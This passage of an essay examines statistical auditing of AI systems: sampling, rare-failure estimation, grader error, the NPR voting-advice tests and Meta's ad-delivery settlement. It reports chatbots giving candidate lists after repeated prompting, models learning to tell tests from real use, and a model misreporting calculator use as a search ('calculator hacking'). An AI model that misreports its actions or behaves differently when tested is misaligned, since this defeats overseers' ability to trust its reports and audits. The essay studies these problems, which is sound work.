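Reweighting also makes the overall estimate less precise. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 outputs in each of two groups that make up 95% and 5% of real use. If the groups have similar failure rates, the estimate of the overall rate is only about as precise as one from 1,100 outputs drawn at random, because the larger group dominates the estimate but supplies only half the sample. That loss of precision is reasonable if the auditor also wants to know how the small group fares.

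Weighting can correct only for differences that someone has measured. If too few older people volunteered, an auditor can give more weight to those who did. But if older people who join video calls for a research project differ from other older people in ways that affect the chatbot's answers, the extra weight goes to people who don't represent the rest. Weighting also can't account for a group that is missing from the sample.

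### The dispute over voting questions

A public argument about the test of seven services began the day before the election. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported the results for the US broadcaster NPR, along with NPR's own test and the companies' replies. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the exchange.

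Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that, in a separate internal check, they had found Claude's answers through the developer interface and the website comparable.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. It had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and a test through the developer interface would not include that change. But bypassing the product doesn't necessarily make a model look worse. In Wang, Baumann and colleagues' comparison, the chat products were on average slightly less accurate than the developer interface. The missing safeguards would also have to be very effective to explain the result, since they would need to prevent about 70% of Claude's errors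 to lower its error rate from one in three to ChatGPT's one in ten.

The testers' reply is better evidence than the claim that a safeguard "may" have been missing, but "comparable" is too vague to settle whether the safeguards affected the results. If the testers sent 300 questions by both routes, and only one route gave a correct answer on a fifth of them, the margin of error for the difference between the two error rates would be about five percentage points. That would rule out the safeguards as an explanation for most of Claude's errors, but they could still explain some. Anthropic could test this directly by running the published questions on its own website and releasing the results.

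Who should do this work depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a system complies, the testers must show that their results carry over to the real product, and if it presumes that the system doesn't comply, the provider must show that they don't. An unrepresentative sample hurts whichever side has the burden.

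In NPR's own test, reporters posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

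OpenAI's reply is right about frequency. Even plain requests for voting advice appear to be rare in Anthropic's logs, and fewer people will press the chatbot after a refusal. But the reply doesn't rebut the narrower claim that the rule can be broken. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time". By that standard, one list of candidates is a valid counterexample, whoever asked for it. Testers need a representative sample to estimate how many people a failure affects, but they can prove that the failure is possible without one.

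### Products that behave differently under test

All these calculations assume that a product behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. The software checked signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

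More laboratory tests would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars would have passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the same pollutants in the laboratory and on the road. In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, they put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments and driving conditions couldn't explain the excess.

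The European Union was already planning road tests and required them for new car models from September 2017. A car has to drive for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, including urban, rural and motorway sections, while portable equipment measures its exhaust. Road tests are harder to cheat but less exact, because traffic, hills and weather vary and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The EU at first allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel, and later reduced the margin. It also set ranges for temperature and altitude, so even a road test has an input domain. Regulators kept the laboratory test because it is better for comparing cars.

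A chatbot provider has more ways to recognise a test than a carmaker does. An auditor's requests may come from new accounts, arrive at regular intervals or repeat the wording of a published list. A provider could direct such traffic to a safer version of the system. It could also produce a misleading result without intending to cheat, for example by training a model on text that includes the test questions. The model itself can also cause the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

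Auditors can make their test accounts look more ordinary, but a provider or a model may still detect the test. Drawing conversations at random from the logs is a stronger defence, because the system has already produced the outputs when the auditor selects them, so neither the provider nor the model could have adjusted its behaviour for those conversations in particular. The provider could still alter the logs afterwards, which is why they are worth checking against volunteers' own copies.

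### The same measure on test and live traffic

The West Virginia study suggests a way to settle the disagreement about test samples. An auditor would choose one rule, one version of the system and one grader, then measure the failure rate twice over the same weeks, once on the test sample, reweighted to match real use, and once on random conversations from the live service, with the users' histories as they were at the time. The grader would not know which source each conversation came from. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, the auditor would need about 2,300 independent conversations from each source for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

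The closest published evidence is OpenAI's results for the October 2025 update to GPT-5. Converting the test results to relative falls in substandard answers makes them comparable with the estimates from live use. For conversations about suicide, substandard answers fell by 61% in the test and an estimated 65% in live use. The falls were 89% and 65% for psychosis and mania, and 94% and about 80% for emotional reliance. The live estimate for psychosis and mania covered a broader set of conversations than the test did. The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three cases but overstated it in two.

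Three comparisons by one company about one update can't settle whether a test sample represents actual users, especially since OpenAI built both measures. Regulators would need the same comparison for several providers, kinds of failure and successive updates. If the test and live failure rates stayed close, a published test population could stand in for real users, and the supporters of sampled certificates would be right about those kinds of failure. If the live rate were consistently about twice the test rate, an authority could still use the test and halve the failure rate it permits. But if the ratio changed unpredictably with each update, no correction would be reliable, and the auditor would have to sample live traffic every time.

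## Whether sampling can find rare failures

A sample can represent real users perfectly and still miss the most serious failures. People will accept some failures, such as an answer that encourages suicide, only if they almost never happen, and a test is unlikely to include failures that rare. Supporters of sampled certificates can answer that the auditor should take a larger sample, but supporters of design limits doubt that any affordable sample would be large enough.

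An auditor needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails in at most one of every 100,000. A large company can afford that test, but at that failure rate, a service that handles a billion conversations a day would still fail about 10,000 times a day. A stricter limit protects more people but requires a larger sample. The table assumes that a person grades each conversation in one minute and works 2,000 hours a year.

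| Highest permitted failure rate | Clean outputs needed (95% confidence) | Working time to grade them | Daily failures at that rate, in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 years | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 years | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25,000 years | 1 |

Levy and Perl use a limit of one in a billion in their braking example and discuss certifying it with 99% confidence. A test that allows no failures would need ln 100 / 10⁻⁹ runs, or about 4.6 billion. Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of one in a billion needs ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which is more than six million years of traffic at a billion conversations a day. Levy and Perl consider it an advantage that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, because everyone can then see the burden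 of proof, which in the Hoeffding case is impossible to meet.

### The argument from aircraft software

Butler and Finelli described the same problem for flight systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

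Developers usually fix each fault they find, so a program improves during testing. Reliability growth models use the record of failures to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and testers would take about 340,000 years to find all 23 faults.

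Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one military command system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers can only gain confidence that a fix hasn't done so by running the program for a long time without a failure.

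*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, makes a similar calculation for driverless cars. US drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so the same test for injuries would need only 3.9 million miles without one. Milder events can therefore provide evidence much sooner, but using them to estimate deaths means assuming that driverless cars have the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers.

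Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the one-in-a-billion range in 16 days. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

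Chatbots partly fit this exception. A provider can run thousands of conversations at once, and 4.6 billion conversations are less than five days' traffic for the service in the table. Test time, which was prohibitive for the aircraft engineers, is therefore a smaller obstacle than grading. Butler and Finelli also point out that testers must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. In addition, any update that might affect compliance with the rule restarts the count.

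### What earlier evidence can add

An auditor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Earlier versions have a record, and the design may rule out some failures. With Bayesian statistics, the auditor can use this evidence to form an initial belief about the failure rate, then update it with test results.

Suppose first that the auditor has no earlier evidence and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean outputs, the probability that the next *n* will also be clean is

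$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}.$$

After 300,000 tests without a failure, there is still an even chance of at least one failure in the next 300,000 conversations. A service with a billion conversations a day handles that many in 26 seconds.

Now suppose the auditor considers the earlier evidence to be worth *b* clean outputs. After *n* more clean outputs, the probability that the failure rate *R* is above a limit *r* is

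$$\Pr(R > r) = (1-r)^{\,b+n}.$$

For 99% confidence in a limit of one in a billion, *b* + *n* has to be about 4.6 billion. If the auditor can run only three million tests (*n*), the earlier evidence (*b*) must supply more than 99.9% of the total. The certificate then depends almost entirely on the auditor's starting belief, which the tests have barely checked. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher software reliability, but not the extreme reliability that some safety-critical systems require.

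Earlier evidence is far more useful when it leaves only a few possibilities. Suppose an assessor has read the code of a payment filter and is 90% sure it works, meaning it fails at most once in a billion payments. If it doesn't work, the assessor expects an obvious fault that lets through 1 forbidden payment in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the assessor can be more than 99% sure the filter works, because a faulty one would have only a 5% chance of passing them all.

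But if a faulty filter would let through only 1 payment in 100 million, the same 3,000 tests would leave the assessor's confidence at 90%. The assessor therefore has to use the design to rule out faults that cause failures too rarely for the tests to reveal but too often to accept. This may be possible for a short piece of payment software, but nobody can yet do it by reading a language model's weights.

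### Estimating failures too rare to count

Like RoMA, several newer methods use more information than a simple count of failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst requests in a test. They start from a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the failure each time someone sends it. A request that the model has just refused may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. The researchers found that among the worst requests, this probability grows in a regular way as the number of requests *n* increases. If *pₙ* is the highest elicitation probability to expect among *n* requests, then approximately

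$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten worst requests in the test.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will produce the failure 4.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 will produce it 13% of the time. A developer could therefore expect failures from requests that nobody has sent yet.

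To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. Some errors were very large, which raised the average error on a logarithmic scale to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests rather than just the worst, had larger errors and was too low 72% of the time.

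These experiments measured the chance that a model would write one particular harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate this chance without sampling, but a real answer could give the same information worded in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts had much smaller relative errors but still missed by an average of 17 percentage points, so the failures were far from rare.

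The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test and that the trend among the ten worst requests will continue. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, within sets of requests they had generated. They note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate elicitation probabilities more efficiently by deliberately making the model less safe. They alter its internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and give each answer a weight to correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. If *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* from the original model, *Q*(*y*) its probability from the unsafe version, and *F*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from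 *k* answers is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,F(y_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version gives it 20% of the time. Each time the answer appears in the unsafe version's sample, it gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.20 = 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be the harmful one, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

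The researchers tried this on five small open models with 313 harmful questions, and their estimates generally agreed with ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many answers. They also showed that checking a single answer per question can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

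Small changes in wording had large effects. Phi-4, another open model, had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate was 19% for one of 25 ordinary rewordings. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues address this by extrapolating from the estimates for many wordings, much as Jones and colleagues do. Their forecasts for unseen wordings were accurate, but they had split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question used to test the forecasts had also been used, in different words, to make them.

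Importance sampling requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots seldom have. It also needs an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that doesn't need the weights. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. In one experiment, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would run on for at least 20,000 tokens. They sent it 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of its answers had at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still produced at least 878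 tokens. In the new set, the longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens, and in the next set 8,118. In the fourth set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000. The estimated probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335,$$

or about 1 in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 requests. An ordinary sample of that size would contain about one such answer.

This works well for length because an 8,000-token answer is measurably closer to 20,000 tokens than an 800-token one. It is harder for harmful advice, since two flat refusals may not show which prompt came closer to eliciting it. Some of the researchers' estimates agreed closely with ordinary sampling, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

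Their prompts were also strings of tokens built from random numbers, not questions from users. When they built the strings from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, the probability of a 20,000-token answer was 55% with one vocabulary and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are suitable for comparing models on the same prompts, not for estimating how often users would see the problem.

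### Why finding failures does not give their rate

Companies also search for rare failures through red teaming, in which people or programs try many attacks and develop the ones that work. This can find in an afternoon failures that random sampling would miss for years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may overlook a small region of inputs where the system fails catastrophically, which would lead to certifying an unsafe system.

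A red team's success rate, like any error rate on deliberately difficult prompts, doesn't measure how often the system fails for users. To estimate that, an auditor would also need to know how often users send the prompts that cause failures. A successful prompt produces a failure rate of 0.1% by itself if it arrives once in every 1,000 conversations, but adds nothing if nobody sends it. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because it may have missed the prompts that cause them. Jones and colleagues warn that searches can find failures too rare to matter and miss more important ones.

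*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of test that OpenAI ran on its own models. The comparison covers types of misbehaviour whose frequency in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Tests using prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Tests using a random sample of ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

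An auditor can combine searching with sampling by grading extra conversations on risky subjects and correcting for their true share of traffic, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. This helps only with failures in subjects the auditor identified as risky. Suppose 1% of conversations concern risky subjects, and the auditor grades 100,000 of these and 100,000 of the rest. Even if the auditor finds no failures in the ordinary sample, the failure rate among all ordinary conversations could be as high as 3 in 100,000. Ordinary conversations are 99% of traffic, so the auditor still can't certify an overall limit of 1 in 100,000, however much is known about the risky subjects.

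### When the grader errs more often than the system

All these calculations assume the grader makes no mistakes. When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber them, as with the detector for signs of psychosis in ChatGPT conversations.

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 0.1%. The grader has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of real failures, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning that it passes 99% of good outputs. The share of outputs it flags is

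$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999 = 0.01089,$$

or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the true failure rate. Only 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8%, of the flags are real failures. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, only about 1 flag in 1,100 would be real.

An auditor who knows how often the grader errs can correct for this. Let *q* be the share of outputs flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. Then

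$$q = sR + f(1-R) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, *R* = (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.1%, the true failure rate. But the auditor has to estimate *f*, and a small error in that estimate ruins the result. An estimate of 0.9% instead of 1% gives a corrected failure rate of 0.21%, more than twice the true figure, and an estimate of 1.1% gives a rate below zero. To estimate *f* to within even 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would need people to check about 38,000 good outputs.

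Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test for certification. People grade a small sample, which shows how often the model grader errs. The model then grades a much larger sample. If the permitted failure rate is δ, the grader should flag a share *q*₀ = *f* + (*s* − *f*)δ of the outputs from a system exactly at the limit. To pass with 95% confidence, a system must have a flagged share below

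$$q_0 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{n} + \delta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1} + (1-\delta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}},$$

where *n* is the number of outputs that the model grades, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of failures and good outputs in the sample that people graded. The terms under the square root allow for chance in the large sample and for errors in the estimates of *s* and *f*.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, this test kept the chance of wrongly certifying a bad system close to 5%. When the model grader was accurate, the test also correctly certified more good systems than using people's grades alone. Other methods of combining the two kinds of grades often did better, but they make it harder to see which of the grader's errors is hurting the results.

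The test is much less helpful for rare failures. In one of the researchers' simulations, the permitted failure rate was 25%. Suppose it is 0.1% instead, the model grades a million outputs, and people have graded 10,000 good outputs and 100 failures. The system then passes only if the grader from the example flags less than about 0.92% of the outputs. But this grader flags about 1% of good outputs, so a system that never failed would be refused a certificate roughly three times in four. The same system would pass if people read 3,000 of its outputs, because they would find no failures. Feng and colleagues' formula for comparing the two approaches implies that a grader with 90% sensitivity helps near a limit of 0.1% only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.07%.

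The researchers acknowledge that their calculations rely on normal curves, which can be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds as a possible replacement. The method also treats people's grades as correct, which is doubtful for subjects such as mental health, where the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers often disagreed with each other.

It is usually better to have people check every flag. Among 100,000 outputs with 100 real failures, the example's grader flags 1,089, and people who read them will find about 90 failures. This check removes the false positives, and dividing 90 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.90 gives the right total of 100. The estimate still depends on that sensitivity figure, which is hard to verify because the ten missed failures are scattered among almost 99,000 outputs that nobody has read. The auditor has to measure sensitivity on known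 failures and hope that unknown ones are no harder to spot.

### Checking forecasts against later counts

Forecasts of rare failures would be more convincing if someone made them before a release and compared them with what happened afterwards. Williams and colleagues come closest to doing this. They took random ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed the last answer from each, and had a new model write a replacement. A grader then counted 20 types of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader counted them in its real conversations with users.

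OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across several GPT-5 models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real counts, although they had updated their software after the release. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which they expect to reduce.

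A forecast should also beat the guess that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than this guess over all 20 types, mainly because many rates hardly moved. Among the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the guess for 8. Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

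These results don't yet extend to the rarest failures. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Using the same grader before and after release also hides some errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable outputs, a doubling of the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the share of flagged outputs by only 8%, and a forecast of no change would look accurate. OpenAI's grader flagged so few simulated answers for calculator hacking that its false-positive rate must have been far below 1%, but it could still have missed the same failures before and after release.

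A better test would use a failure that occurs about once in a million conversations. Before release, the developer would publish forecasts from extrapolation, importance sampling and simulation, each with a margin of error. After release, an independent auditor would draw 100 million conversations from the logs. This sample should contain about 100 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would flag around 10,000 conversations, which people could read in about 170 hours. The auditor would also add known failures to the sample to see how many the grader missed.

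One accurate forecast could be luck, so the comparison would have to cover many releases and kinds of failure. If the forecasts were nearly always within a factor of three, an authority could make its limit three times stricter and accept a forecast in place of millions of clean runs. If errors as large as the one for calculator hacking kept appearing without warning, a failure forecast at 1 in a million could really occur at 1 in 50,000. The authority would then have to require design limits for any failure that would be intolerable at that rate.

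## Whether meeting an agreed metric shows lawful treatment

A provider may measure its failure rate accurately and keep it below a regulator's limit, but that may not settle whether the provider broke the law when its system failed a particular person.

Supporters of sampled certificates see an agreed numerical target as an improvement on a vague duty, such as the duty not to discriminate. With a target, engineers know what to build, auditors know what to measure, and anyone with the data can check the result. Critics object that a company owes many of its legal duties to each person separately, so it cannot meet them by treating people well on average. On that view, a metric can be evidence of lawful treatment but cannot define it.

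The US government's case against Meta over housing advertisements is useful for examining this disagreement because the parties agreed on numerical targets, a court supervised them, and independent researchers later tested the result.

### A settlement without a ruling

Nearly six years before the settlement, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers hide some of their advertisements from African Americans. In August 2018, a federal housing official filed a complaint about these targeting options and how Facebook delivered advertisements, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*.

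Ad delivery can discriminate even when the advertiser does not. Suppose a landlord asks Facebook to show an advertisement to any adult in a city. The landlord's budget is too small to reach everyone, so an algorithm predicts who is likely to respond and gives those people priority. If the predictions correlate with race or sex, the advertisement may largely miss a group that the landlord never meant to exclude.

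The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022. It alleged that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics such as race (disparate treatment) and that Meta's algorithms affected protected groups differently (disparate impact). According to a Justice Department court filing, Meta denied the allegations and disputed that the Act applied to this conduct, but settled to avoid litigation.

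According to a Justice Department summary of the case, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Act. It also stopped using a tool that looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build a new delivery system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). In January 2023, the department announced that the two sides had agreed on numerical targets for the VRS, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

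No court decided whether Meta's original system was unlawful, so the targets define only compliance with the settlement. Meeting them does not prove that Meta complied with the Fair Housing Act.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The VRS compares an advertisement's *eligible audience* with its *actual audience*. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people in that group who have seen this advertisement. Each display counts as one *impression*, so one person can account for many.

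To measure the eligible audience for the settlement's targets, Meta draws a random sample for each advertisement every day, aiming for 6,000 users. Users who see more advertisements count for more. If *wᵢ* is the number that user *i* saw in the past 30 days, the eligible share of group *g* is

$$E_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not store their race, so it estimates this from their surname and area with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the racial mix of people who have the surname *s*, then adjusts it for how likely each group is to live in the area *a*:

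$$P(g \mid s,a) = \frac{P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid g)}{\sum_h P(h \mid s)\,P(a \mid h)}.$$

Suppose 65% of people with a certain surname are White and 35% are African American, and African Americans are 2.5 times as likely as White people to live in the user's area. The probability that the user is African American is then 0.35 × 2.5 / (0.35 × 2.5 + 0.65), or about 57%. Meta assigns a user to a group when the probability exceeds 50%, so it counts this user as African American, although about 43% of such users are White.

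Meta then adds random noise to the totals for each estimated racial group. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it harder to work out an individual's estimated race from the totals.

Next, the system compares the eligible shares with the shares of the advertisement's impressions that each group actually received, *A_g*. The settlement calls the difference *variance*, which is unrelated to the variance that statisticians calculate:

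$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - A_g|.$$

The variance is a form of earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move to turn it into another. If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. Moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would make the two distributions match.

Finally, the VRS adjusts delivery by changing the advertiser's bids, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Ads compete for each user in an auction, where an ad's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality rating. With a bid of 0.50, a 4% chance and a rating of 0.01, an ad scores 0.03 and loses to a rival that scores 0.032. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the score rises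 to 0.034 and the ad wins. A machine learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex.

Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, writes in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the system keeps measuring and adjusting throughout a campaign.

### What the targets permit

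The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a limit of 5% or 10%. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's figures every four months. The table gives coverage for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. The 2023 figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024), and the 2024 figures come from its report of the same name published in October 2024.

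| Variance limit | Target coverage | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for the wider set of advertisements with at least 300 impressions, so the VRS succeeded by the settlement's measure.

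A variance of 10% can hide a large shortfall for a small group. Suppose the eligible audience is 55% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, and these groups receive 63%, 17%, 9% and 11% of the impressions. The variance is ½ × (8 + 3 + 6 + 1) = 9%, so the advertisement is within the 10% limit, although African Americans receive 40% less than their eligible share. If they made up 10% of the eligible audience, Meta could never show them the advertisement and still report a variance of 10%.

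Variance also doesn't show which group lost out. A hundred advertisements could each have a variance of 9%. If a different group lost out each time, the effects on any one person would tend to cancel out, but if African Americans lost out every time, they would see far fewer housing advertisements overall. In both cases, every advertisement would be within the 10% limit, so coverage would be 100%.

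The VRS measures sex and race separately, so it can miss people who belong to a particular combination. For example, an eligible audience might contain equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, all equally active. If Meta divides the impressions equally between White men and Black women, half go to each sex and half to each race. Both variances are then zero, although no White woman or Black man has seen the advertisement. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the nonprofit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) criticises this gap and points out that the VRS does not cover other grounds such as disability and national origin. The Fair Housing Act covers these, along with religion and family status.

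Supporters of the targets can fairly reply that some variance is unavoidable. Even if delivery ignored sex entirely, an advertisement with 300 independent impressions and an evenly divided audience would have about an 8% chance of a variance above 5%. With 1,000 impressions the chance is about 0.2%, and with a million it is effectively zero. Britain's gambling regulator accounts for this effect of sample size by narrowing the tolerance for a slot machine's payout as people play more games, but Meta's limits stay the same for campaigns of any size.

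The targets also rose in stages. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the required coverage at 10% variance by estimated race was 72.2% in April 2023, 76.1% in August and 81.0% in December. Coverage of 75% would have met the target in April but not in December, although the Fair Housing Act had not changed. This suggests the targets reflect how quickly Meta could improve its system more than how much disparity the law allows.

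### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The settlement required Meta to supply any information needed to verify its compliance. For each housing advertisement, Guidehouse received the total number of eligible and actual impressions in each group. It recalculated variance and coverage from these totals, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were correct.

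Guidehouse did not have data on individual users or impressions, so it invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements to test the steps that needed such data. Meta ran its sampling and race estimation on this data 30 times, and Guidehouse compared the results with its own. Because invented users cannot be shown advertisements, the test checked only how Meta measures delivery, not how it delivers advertisements.

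The October 2024 report makes six observations, four from the synthetic data and two from Meta's data for May to August.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
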